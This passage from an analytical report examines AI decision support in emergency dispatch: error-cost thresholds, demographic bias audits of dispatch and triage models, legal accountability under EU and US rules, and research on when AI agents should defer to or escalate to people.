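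Following every alert would therefore have been worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance and a physician to someone who does not need them. Most patients in cardiac arrest die even when the dispatcher recognises it, so a miss lowers the chance of survival only somewhat. On the same assumptions as the earlier survival estimate, which used South Korean data, recognising the 54 arrests would have meant about two more people surviving in good neurological condition, with roughly 770 unneeded full responses for each additional survivor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else those crews could have been doing.

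The threshold also depends on how the dispatcher responds to the alert. In the invented example below, failing to act on a real arrest counts as 1,000 units of harm.

| Action | Cost if there is no arrest | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about breathing | 1 | 0.1% |
| Send a full response on a quiet night | 20 | 2.0% |
| Send a full response when ambulances are short | 50 | 4.8% |

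Cardiac arrests made up 0.7% of the calls in Copenhagen, so under this weighting of the errors a dispatcher should ask about breathing on every call, as the protocol there already requires. A 3.4% chance of an arrest would justify a full response on the quiet night but not during the shortage, so software with one fixed threshold would recommend the wrong response in one of those situations.

The rule works only if the software's score can be read as a probability, so that about 3% of calls with a score of 0.03 should turn out to be arrests. This property is called calibration. Lee and colleagues reviewed 11 studies that developed models for dispatch. None had assessed calibration or reported a decision-curve analysis, which uses this kind of threshold to test whether following a model would do more good than harm. A centre that bought one of these models would have no published basis for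 choosing where to set the alert.

### What the 28-to-1 ratio leaves out

The ratio counts unneeded responses but not their effect on other patients. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that following every alert would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. The calculation treats each of the 1,519 extra responses as an additional ambulance. Dispatchers had probably already sent an ordinary ambulance to some of those patients, in which case the main addition would have been the physician's vehicle.

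The harm would have depended largely on timing. If each extra response had occupied a crew for half an hour, they would have taken up about 760 hours over the 16 months of the trial, or an hour and a half a day. This might have delayed nobody on a quiet night, but during a shortage someone with chest pain might have waited half an hour longer. Physicians' vehicles are probably scarcer than ambulances, but the paper does not report how much busier they would have been.

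A false alert also distracts the dispatcher during a call that may concern another emergency, such as severe bleeding. The ratio leaves this out. It also depends on dispatchers continuing to obey alerts that, in calls where the dispatchers had heard nothing alarming, would nearly always be wrong.

Counting only the 54 additional arrests understates the benefit of the alerts. Dispatchers who obeyed every alert would also have responded about 20 seconds sooner to the 296 arrests that they recognised in the group with alerts, and a full comparison would include the value of that time.

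### When the software advises sending less help

A false cardiac arrest alert gives a patient higher priority than they need, while a wrong recommendation to transfer a call to a nurse line delays an ambulance for a patient who needs one, which may be dangerous.

The same two losses apply, but the decision is reversed. *p* is now the probability that the caller needs an ambulance quickly. The expected loss is *p* × *M* from transferring the caller and (1 − *p*) × *F* from sending an ambulance. Transferring is better only if *p* is below *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

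If a miss is 28 times as bad as an unneeded response, sending a response is justified when the chance of an emergency is above about 3.4%. To break even, a cardiac arrest alert would then need to be right only once in 29 times, while a prompt to transfer a caller would need to be right 28 times in 29. The real ratio will vary, because a delay matters less for a broken wrist than for a cardiac arrest, but it would be unreasonable to accept the same error rate from both kinds of software.

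The rarity of emergencies, which makes alerts look bad, also makes diversion look good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 callers with apparently minor complaints need an ambulance quickly. Software diverts 5,000 of the callers, including 30 of those 100. It is right about 99.4% of the people it diverts, but it has diverted 30% of the emergencies. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.4%, but a centre needs to know the share of emergencies diverted.

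The same thing happens with human call-takers. On Copenhagen's medical helpline, Wenstrup and colleagues found that 0.105% of the calls that call-takers had not recognised as strokes were strokes, but those calls contained 47% of the strokes in the test. This is also a reason not to assume that a nurse will catch the mistake after a bad transfer. The helpline's callers had chosen that number themselves, but its staff also had to find a few serious cases among many minor ones.

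A model can be more accurate overall and still make more of the errors that endanger patients. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by Wang and colleagues in which a triage model was right in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. The model over-triaged fewer cases than the specialists (31.1% against 45.7%) but under-triaged more (8.1% against 6.7%). For every 1,000 patients, it would over-triage 146 fewer and under-triage 14 more. The model would be an improvement only if under-triaging a patient is less than about ten times as bad as over-triaging one.

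The harm from a false diversion is also harder to detect. When an ambulance crew reaches someone who is not in cardiac arrest, they know at once that the alert was false. If a dispatcher wrongly sends a caller to a nurse, the caller might phone back, travel to hospital by car or die at home, and the dispatch centre might never find out. Blomberg and colleagues could count the arrests their software had missed because Denmark's national registry of cardiac arrests includes those that nobody recognised during the call. Seattle has no equivalent record because it does not follow up the callers it transfers.

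A centre that relied on its own records would therefore see nearly all of its unneeded ambulance trips but few of its harmful diversions. If it kept adjusting the software to reduce the errors it could see, it would divert more people without learning how many were harmed.

### Unequal errors on recorded calls

Wenstrup and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of errors across patient groups. In every group, their stroke software had higher sensitivity and positive predictive value than the call-takers.

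| Patients | Sensitivity, call-takers | Sensitivity, software | Positive predictive value, call-takers | Positive predictive value, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 53.9% | 63.7% | 21.0% | 28.1% |
| Women | 51.3% | 62.3% | 13.9% | 21.9% |
| Under 65 | 50.5% | 54.1% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| 65 and over | 53.5% | 66.3% | 23.7% | 31.6% |

The software seems to do worse for women, mainly because a smaller share of its alerts about them were right. The difference in how common strokes were is enough to explain this gap. Strokes accounted for 0.27% of the calls about men and 0.18% of those about women. If they had been as common in calls about women as in calls about men, the software's positive predictive value for women would have been about 29%, slightly higher than for men. The call-takers' value for women would have been about 19%, still a little lower than for men. The researchers offer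 other explanations, suggesting that the software may have learned the call-takers' bias, that women's symptoms may be harder to identify, or that the training data contained too few women with strokes.

Sensitivity is a better measure of whether the software overlooks women, and it differed by only 1.4 percentage points between women and men. Human dispatchers show a similarly small difference for cardiac arrest. Based on the counts in *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*, dispatchers recognised about 84% of arrests in women and 85% in men, among arrests they had a chance to recognise.

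The difference by age is larger. The software found 12.8 percentage points more strokes than the call-takers did in older patients, but only 3.6 points more in younger patients. Using it alone would have raised detection in both groups but widened the gap between them from 3 points to about 12. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, because older age is itself a reason to suspect a stroke. The software also wrongly flagged 1.2% of older patients without a stroke, compared with 0.2% of younger ones.

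Language barriers may make the software more likely to miss cardiac arrests, but this effect has not been measured well. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) examined the errors that the cardiac arrest software made during the Copenhagen trial. Lee and colleagues report that the arrests the software missed often involved a language barrier, a misleading description of the symptoms or a caller who said the patient was breathing normally. They do not give separate error rates for callers who spoke little Danish, and they rate the 2023 study as having a high risk of bias.

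A plausible cause is that the software was trained on Danish calls, while some dispatchers could also speak English or German. Switching to English might therefore have helped a dispatcher understand the caller while making the software less accurate.

Language barriers also slow human dispatchers. They added 18 seconds to the time taken to recognise a cardiac arrest and delayed the start of CPR instructions by 44 seconds, according to *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a review of research on telephone CPR. Bringing an interpreter into the call also takes time. If the software also works worst for these callers, dispatchers will get the least help from it on calls where they especially need it.

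Dispatch centres can reduce some of this delay without AI. Los Angeles replaced the scripted protocol it had used for 25 years with one it designed itself. *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Sanko, Feng and colleagues, 2021) covers 597 cardiac arrest calls from before and after the change. When callers had limited English, dispatchers using the new protocol recognised arrests sooner and gave CPR instructions more often. The study was not randomised, so other changes in the city may have contributed.

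Accent is another concern, because software that misunderstands a caller's words has less to base an alert on. Transcription is difficult regardless of accent. Lee and colleagues describe one study in which the best of three speech recognisers had a word error rate of 42%, meaning that wrong, missing and added words totalled 42% of the number of words spoken. Wenstrup and colleagues had no data on their callers' accent, language, race or ethnicity, but they cite earlier call-centre research that found more transcription errors for non-native speakers, and they expect similar results from their own model.

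The largest gap in this evidence is error rates by race, which none of these studies of recorded calls reports. Lee and colleagues also found demographic reporting incomplete across the research they reviewed. Few systems have been used long enough and studied closely enough to fill the gap. Miles, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, reviewed 236 publications and found that fewer than 5% documented sustained use together with an evaluation. Seattle has published no error rates by group for its nurse-line prompts, although the city's technology officer warned about bias in 2019.

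### Simulated audits of language models

Researchers have measured racial and religious bias more directly in language models, but with written scenarios instead of real calls. In the largest such test for dispatch, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to assign police priorities to invented emergency calls on a five-level scale, from no police response to an immediate specialised one. No police force had deployed the system they tested.

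The researchers wrote 15 pairs of transcripts that differed in one detail. In the pairs about religion, only one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In the pairs about race, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other did not mention race. The pairs about gender swapped a man for a woman. The researchers instructed the models to consider only the incident. They ran each version 30 times per model in both English and Mandarin Chinese, which produced 19,800 answers.

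The average change in priority was 0.193 levels for religious appearance, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. These averages ignore direction, so increases and decreases in different scenarios do not cancel out. An average of 0.193 would result if about one answer in five moved by one level.

Nearly all of the change came from ambiguous calls. The average change was 0.207 levels in the nine scenarios where the right priority was unclear, such as someone loitering near a monument, and 0.015 in the six that described violence in progress. The threshold rule helps explain this, because a small bias can change the decision in a borderline case but not when the evidence puts a call far above the threshold for an urgent response.

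The bias sometimes ran against the expected stereotype. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag by 0.385 levels in English, but lowered that of the call about loitering by 0.233. A few models caused most of this decrease, particularly Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the priority by 1.667 levels. When a caller reported that a man had followed her home, describing him as Black lowered the priority by 0.220 levels, so a caller who accurately described such a man would wait longer for the police. Guey and colleagues think that safety training may have overcorrected for racial bias, but their data cannot confirm this.

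The results also varied with language and model. The effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the effect of race was about twice as large in English. Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest average change, at 0.033 levels, and DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest, at 0.269. A centre would therefore need to test its chosen model in each language its callers speak.

These effect sizes are somewhat uncertain because each group had only five scenarios, and a different set could have changed the order of the results. The 30 runs also provide less information than their number suggests, because the researchers had turned off the models' randomness and varied only the opening and closing phrases of the call, using ten pairs of phrases three times each. The reported p-values therefore probably overstate the certainty. The researchers did not decide which priority was correct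 for each call, so the audit measures inconsistency, not how many emergencies a model would miss.

The figures also cannot be applied to ambulance calls. A higher priority usually benefits the patient in a medical call, but in a police call it may help a victim or send armed officers to an innocent man who has left his bag behind.

A second audit is medically closer to dispatch, although it concerns hospital triage. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source models on 352 records from a children's emergency department. They added one phrase at a time to the records, such as "requires interpreter at triage", told the models to ignore such details, and counted how often the urgency rating changed anyway. They excluded one model from the bias analysis because it gave different answers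 when given the same case again.

Neither size nor medical training reliably reduced the problem. Across all the added phrases, GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, and MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model, each changed the urgency in 41% of cases. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on triage cases had the lowest rate, 5%. It still responded to medical facts, raising the urgency in every case when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure.

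Aljohani and colleagues also separated under-triage from over-triage, which is essential because the two affect patients so differently. Before the extra training, when told that the family spoke English, the small model lowered the urgency in 14.2% of cases and raised it in 4.8%. When told that the family needed an interpreter, it lowered the urgency in 8.8% of cases and raised it in 17.1%. Children whose families needed an interpreter were thus more likely to get a higher priority, while those from English-speaking families were at greater risk of under-triage, a difference that an overall rate of change would have hidden.

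Even the phrase saying that the family spoke English changed the model's answer in 19% of cases, perhaps because any added text can affect it. Comparing each phrase only with the original record therefore mixes the effect of language with the effect of adding words, so comparing the English phrase with the interpreter phrase gives a better estimate of bias.

Both audits used written text, so they could not detect errors that arise when software processes a caller's speech. To test for those errors before using its own system on live calls, a centre could record the same emergency script in several accents and languages, play the recordings to the system and compare how often and how quickly the alert appeared.

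After launch, an emergency service would need to compare error rates between groups of callers on real calls, using registry or hospital records to find the missed emergencies. Large gaps would show up fairly quickly. If a tenth of Copenhagen's 1,110 cardiac arrest calls had involved a language barrier, the researchers could have estimated the software's sensitivity for that group to within about seven percentage points. Detecting a gap of two or three points would take many more calls, probably from several centres that recorded the caller's language in the same way.

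## Who is accountable when an AI-assisted call goes wrong

When AI advice contributes to a patient's death, responsibility may lie with the dispatcher, the agency that runs the centre, a contractor such as a nurse line, or the vendor that built the software. European Union law gives vendors and agencies specific duties, but these do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the most relevant federal text, guidance on medical software, does not mention 911. The two invented calls below show how responsibility might be divided.

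### A correct alert that the dispatcher ignores

A man in a European city reports that his father has collapsed. The dispatcher asks whether the father is breathing, and the caller says "sort of". Half a minute later, her screen shows an alert for suspected cardiac arrest. She has already asked about breathing, so she does not ask again. She sends an ambulance but gives no CPR instructions, and the father, who is in cardiac arrest, dies.

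Ignoring the alert does not prove that the dispatcher was careless. In Copenhagen, only about one alert in 29 was correct when the dispatcher did not already suspect an arrest. It would be fairer to criticise her for not asking again about breathing, especially if the centre had told staff to do so after an alert. "Sort of" is itself a warning sign, so she might have been at fault even without the software.

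The agency is responsible for the instructions and training it gave the dispatcher. Published accounts of the Copenhagen trial differ on what dispatchers had to do after an alert. If an agency's instructions were that unclear, it would have little basis for disciplining a dispatcher.

The vendor's software was right, so the family would have a weak case against the vendor unless the alert was easy to overlook. A contractor could be liable only if it contributed to the failure, for example if it ran the servers and the alert arrived late.

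Even a clear mistake may not lead to compensation. The family would normally have to show that the mistake caused the death, which is hard because most patients in cardiac arrest die even when the dispatcher recognises the arrest. Some courts do compensate families for a lost chance of survival.

The most important records would be the call audio and a log of when the alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen. A log of when the software generated the alert would not be enough, because the system might have suppressed it.

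### A wrong prompt that the dispatcher follows

In a US city, a 58-year-old man tells 911 that he feels sick and tired and that his jaw aches. A prompt suggests the nurse line, and the dispatcher transfers him. The nurse orders an ambulance ten minutes later, but it takes another 50 minutes to arrive. The man is having a heart attack and dies.

The dispatcher's responsibility depends on whether the protocol allowed the transfer. If she skipped a question about chest pain because the prompt had already appeared, she made a mistake, and the software contributed to it. If she asked every question and the protocol allowed the transfer, the protocol, the software or both are at fault.

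The agency chose to use the prompts. If, like Seattle, it has not followed up on transferred callers, it would struggle to show that it had good reason to think the prompts were safe.

The contractor is responsible for the nurse's assessment and, if it also runs the ambulance, for the 50-minute wait. It may have owed the patient a faster response even if its contract with the city set no time limit for such ambulances.

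One wrong prompt would not prove that the vendor's product was defective, because even good software is sometimes wrong. The case against the vendor would be stronger if the vendor knew that its software often missed heart attacks, or had trained it on past transfers without finding out what happened to the patients.

The records of a single call cannot show whether the prompt changed anything, since the dispatcher might have transferred the man anyway. The agency could estimate the likelihood that the prompt made a difference only if it had suppressed a random share of its prompts for comparison.

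Pamela Hogan was transferred before the live prompts existed, so the lawsuit over her death in Seattle does not show how a court would divide responsibility for an AI-assisted call.

### What European law requires

Apart from its bans, the EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for uses it classifies as high-risk. Its list of these uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls" or to set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid (point 5(d)). It therefore covers rankings like the one in the Swedish trial as well as alerts.

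Software can be high-risk even if a person makes the decision. The European Commission's draft examples include a system that listens to live calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency and assists the call-taker, which closely matches Copenhagen's software. The Commission considers this system high-risk because it helps to classify the call. Software that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords falls outside point 5(d).

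The examples come from draft guidelines that the Commission put out for consultation in mid-2026. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. Regulators will probably use the guidelines as a starting point, although they are not law.

The Act divides duties between the "provider", usually the vendor, and the "deployer", here the agency. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The article does not specify how much time they should have. It requires two people to verify a match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, but has no such rule for emergency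 calls.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk to health or safety. If the agency identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor and then the regulator. But an agency that does not follow up with diverted callers may never learn of such an incident.

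Agencies must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Neither Seattle nor New Orleans has explicitly told callers about its AI during calls. The article contains no guidance on how to do this when someone is reporting a cardiac arrest. A notice on a website would reach few callers.

### When the European duties begin

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

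The rules apply to systems already in use by that date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the first invented call took place in 2028 and the alert software had been running unchanged since 2026, the agency might not yet have any of these duties.

This gives agencies a reason to avoid updating old software, even when an update would make it safer. The Swedish team retrained its model twice in less than four years, and it is unclear whether retraining alone would count as a significant change and make the duties apply sooner.

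Software that is legally a medical device may have a later deadline. National Law Review explains that the Act treats AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, as a separate group whose duties start on 2 August 2028. Several of the Commission's examples, including hospital triage software, cover only systems without diagnostic functions. The example of live support for call-takers has no such limit, so cardiac arrest alerts would probably have to meet the 2027 date even if they also count as medical devices.

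The AI Act mainly provides for enforcement by regulators, not compensation for families. It also lets each country decide how far regulators can fine public bodies, which run many of Europe's dispatch centres.

A family could instead sue under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. They would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. Courts can order the vendor to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The directive would help more if the software gave a wrong prompt than if the dispatcher ignored a correct alert.

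### What applies in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, but Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, must support or advise a health care professional, and must let that professional review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software.

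Cardiac arrest alerts would probably fail the last condition. In its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis for advice on an urgent decision. Its examples of regulated devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as a stroke, and alerts a professional.

The guidance does not mention dispatchers. It defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified to administer health care, which may not include a 911 dispatcher without clinical training. Alerts to dispatchers fall outside the exemption either way, because it covers only software that advises health care professionals, and even dispatchers who qualify have too little time to review the advice.

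It is harder to say whether nurse-line prompts are medical devices. Software that fails the exemption can be a device only if it has a medical purpose, and a vendor could argue that a prompt merely directs calls. In the closest example in the guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against certain software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain. It does intend to regulate similar software for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment. A 911 call is more like the acute case.

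The Seattle fire chief said that the prompts depended partly on the caller's pace and tone. The FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough or a spoken sentence as a device because it analyses a signal, so a vendor whose software analyses more than words has a weaker claim to the exemption. Seattle's software may still not be a device, since a caller's tone may have nothing to do with a diagnosis.

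If a tool is a medical device, its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The maker must also report deaths the device may have caused, which would give investigators a record outside the dispatch centre.

Other federal material on AI in 911 centres is advisory. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* promotes AI call triage as a way to cope with surges in calls. Holcomb's *SAFECOM and National Council of Statewide Interoperability Coordinators (NCSWIC) develop Artificial Intelligence* describes AI as a decision-support tool that needs "significant evaluation". Neither sets a minimum accuracy or requires a centre to publish its errors.

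Professional standards are also at an early stage. In October 2025, APCO International announced a standard on AI in emergency communications centres that would cover training, cybersecurity, and ethical and legal questions. In late November 2026, its website still described a working group and showed no published standard. *APCO Announces the Final Approval and Publication of Quality Assurance* reports that APCO International has added guidance on AI to its separate standard for reviewing dispatchers' work. That guidance could help centres review individual calls, but it does not replace testing the software.

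State law seems to contain little that is specific to these tools. *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), compiled by the law firm Steptoe, lists four enacted measures from Illinois, New York and Virginia, none with a title about emergency calls. This is weak evidence, because the tracker covers current sessions and an older or more general law could still apply.

Negligence law applies whether or not AI was involved, but many states protect 911 centres and their staff from claims over ordinary mistakes. That protection usually doesn't cover gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The family in the second invented call might therefore find it easier to sue the nurse-line company than the city.

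Washington State gives public emergency services less protection from lawsuits. In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), a couple sued after a fire crew went to the wrong building, delaying medical help, although the caller had given the correct address. The state supreme court rejected the city's defence that it owed a duty only to the public at large. The case did not involve AI, but it suggests that Seattle could not rely on that defence if it mishandled a call after an AI prompt.

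Vendors may also have some protection from liability. A federal statute, 47 U.S.C. § 615a, gives 911 centres, their staff and their vendors at least as much protection on mobile and internet calls as they have on landline calls. How much this helps an AI company depends on state law and on whether a court considers the company one of the centre's vendors under the statute.

### Whether the dispatcher really has the final say

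Agencies often answer concerns about AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Seattle Fire Department says dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt.

There are good reasons to leave the decision with the dispatcher, who can hear the caller, ask another question and recognise an unusual situation that the software's designers never considered. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers' suspicions of cardiac arrest were also correct far more often than the software's alerts.

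A dispatcher's right to override AI advice is useful only if she can tell when the advice is wrong. She can check a cardiac arrest alert by asking again about breathing, but no single question can rule out a heart attack before she follows a prompt to refer the caller to a nurse line. The right to override is therefore less reassuring for these prompts than for cardiac arrest alerts.

More time does not guarantee better decisions. Swedish dispatchers had minutes to choose and could consult nurses, but overriding the software's ranking still led to fewer correct choices overall, as measured by patients' vital signs.

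Giving a dispatcher the final say can also leave her with the blame whatever she does. If she ignores a correct alert, the log contains the alert she ignored. If she follows a wrong prompt, the agency can argue that she was free to refuse it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

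Hindsight makes it even harder to judge the dispatcher fairly. After the first invented call, investigators would start with a death and an alert that proved correct, without seeing the many false alerts that dispatchers had rightly disregarded. To be fair to the dispatcher, they would have to ask what a competent colleague would have done without knowing how the call ended.

US and European regulators respond differently to the problem that a professional making an urgent decision may be unable to check the software's advice. The FDA sees this as a reason to regulate the software. The EU also regulates the software, but expects human oversight to catch some of the remaining errors.

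The FDA also states that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, citing a 2004 conference paper. The Copenhagen trial, in which alerts hardly changed what dispatchers did, does not fit that claim well. But the argument about time does not depend on automation bias, because a dispatcher who has no time to check the advice may just as easily reject a correct alert as accept a wrong one.

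A specialist quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an alternative proposed by the researcher Ben Green that would put more of the burden on the institution. An agency would have to justify and evaluate an AI system, then submit it for democratic approval.

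The agency and vendor make the most important choices before the call: where to set the threshold, how to train staff, and whether anyone will check on diverted callers. It is fair to ask a dispatcher why she skipped a question, but she should not have to answer for a threshold she did not set or an error rate nobody measured.

### What a review would need to see

An investigation of either invented call would need records from several organisations.

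| Question | Record | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| What did the caller say? | Audio of the whole call, including any transfer | Agency, nurse line |
| Did the advice reach the screen, and when? | Display log, with the software version and threshold | Agency, vendor |
| What did the dispatcher do next? | Audio, entries on screen and units sent | Agency |
| What was she supposed to do? | Instructions and training records from that date | Agency |
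| How reliable was this kind of advice? | Outcomes of similar calls, with and without it | Agency, vendor, hospitals |
| What happened to the patient? | Ambulance times, hospital and death records | Contractor, hospitals, registries |

European law requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the names of the people who verified a match. For emergency calls, it does not expressly require a record of what the dispatcher saw or how they responded.

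A log can be technically complete and still not show why a dispatcher didn't accept an alert. Suppose it records an alert at 14:02:10 and no acceptance. The dispatcher may have overlooked the alert, considered and rejected it, or been about to repeat the breathing question when the caller hung up. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the logging duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues for recording how people and software share a task, because many failures arise from that interaction and not from the software's output alone.

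The system could record more without adding to dispatchers' work by automatically noting whether the alert was visible and which question came next. Asking dispatchers to type a reason for every rejected alert would be a mistake, because it would distract them from the caller and could push them towards accepting alerts to avoid the work.

Agencies must keep logs under their control for at least six months, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that the same minimum applies to vendors. Six months may be too short. Seattle's live prompts began in December 2023, but most residents could not have known about them until June 2026. If the city had kept logs for only six months, it would by then have deleted those from roughly the first two years.

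An agency's contract can require the vendor to keep records longer, ideally for at least as long as families have to sue. It should also require records of calls in which no alert appeared and of periods when the software was down. Otherwise, a dispatcher who saw no alert and missed a cardiac arrest could not show whether the software had found nothing or had not been running.

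## What dispatch teaches about when AI agents should defer or escalate

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending email. At each step it can act, ask a person and continue with the answer, hand over the whole task, or stop. The person may be busy, asleep or supervising several other agents. Emergency dispatch poses the same problem, with less time to decide. Its two randomised trials measured what working professionals did with software's advice on real cases, which few studies of agents do.

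### The cost of asking

Computer science research on "learning to defer" trains models to decide when to answer and when to leave the decision to a person. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use a classifier to predict the answer and a rejector to decide who should answer. Both learn from past decisions by the person the system will work with. The system can therefore defer on cases that person handles well and keep hard cases that the person is more likely than the model to get wrong.

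The basic cost formula charges the system for its own errors when it answers and for the person's errors when it defers. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a common version with a fixed charge for consulting the person:

Cost of deferring = α × (1 if the person is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

Here α is the harm an error does and β is the price of the person's time. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) lets the extra charge vary from case to case, which leaves room for the harm done by waiting. With a separate term for delay, the comparison becomes:

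- Expected cost of acting = *a* × *E*
- Expected cost of asking = *h* × *E* + *R* + *D*

The agent is wrong with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*. *E* is the harm from an error, *R* is the cost of the person's time, and *D* is the harm that builds up while the agent waits. Asking is the better choice when

*a* > *h* + (*R* + *D*) ÷ *E*

Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong, the person has a 5% chance, an error does 100 units of harm, and taking up the person's time does 5. Acting alone then does 20 units of harm on average, while asking does 10 plus the harm from the delay. If that harm grows by one unit a minute, the agent should ask only if it expects an answer within ten minutes.

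The wait depends on how many other cases the agent has already sent to the same person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for every case in the queue and proves that the best policy is a threshold that changes with the backlog. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a reviewer takes two minutes per case, and the penalties are 1 unit for each minute of waiting, 2 for a review and 40 for an error. With an empty queue, the total penalty for asking is 4 units, so the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 10%. With four cases ahead, the penalty for asking is 12 units and the threshold rises to 30%.

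The busier the person is, the more the agent does alone, including cases it is unsure about. Similarly, New Orleans lets its voice agent answer only when all operators are busy. But operators are often busy because something unusual has happened, such as a storm or an attack, and the software's estimate of its own accuracy may be least reliable then.

Saketos and colleagues also assume that the expert is always right. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) drops this assumption and tests a method on experts whose availability and accuracy change. In some runs, the experts drift between perfect answers and random guesses. A tired supervisor has a higher *h* in the formula above, so asking becomes less useful as well as slower.

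### How well agents judge when to ask

The formula requires the agent to know its own chance of error, and agents often misjudge this badly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Estimates made before the agent began tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made in a review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Agents gave the most realistic estimates when told to look for bugs in the work.

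In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) directly tested the decision to escalate. They gave eight language models prediction tasks based on records of human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. They usually also told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that kind of case.

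Given the same information, the models escalated at very different rates. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%. For two other models, the fitted threshold for escalating half was above 100%, so they would escalate more than half of their cases even at a stated accuracy of 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

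Training taught a small Qwen model to calculate when to escalate, but not to judge its own accuracy. When an error carried four times the penalty of escalating, the right rule was to escalate below 75% accuracy. The model followed this rule in 62% of cases, and in 79% when the researchers both stated the penalties and let it reason at length. After they trained it to write out the expected penalty, it was right almost every time. But when they removed the accuracy figure, which nobody supplies on most real tasks, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

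An agent may also fail to notice that it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed or made unclear. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being told how quick. It could question a simulated colleague, who gave a missing detail only when asked about it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks when it had all the details and 39% when it had to decide what to ask. On the programming tasks, its completion rate fell from 69% to 9%.

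These drops exaggerate how often the agents misjudged a single gap, because missing one of several was enough to fail the task. A fairer measure is the share of gaps that an agent asked about, which was at best 61% on database tasks and 36% on programming tasks. In both cases, fewer than 55% of that agent's questions were relevant. The weakness is probably not permanent, because stronger models have appeared since these ones from early 2026, and Trinh and colleagues improved a smaller model's questions through training. Their simulated colleague answered immediately, so the test did not measure whether agents can judge when a question is worth a long wait for the answer.

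Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to get approval for an action. Anthropic acknowledges that these counts don't show whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments.

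### Measuring the person and the software together

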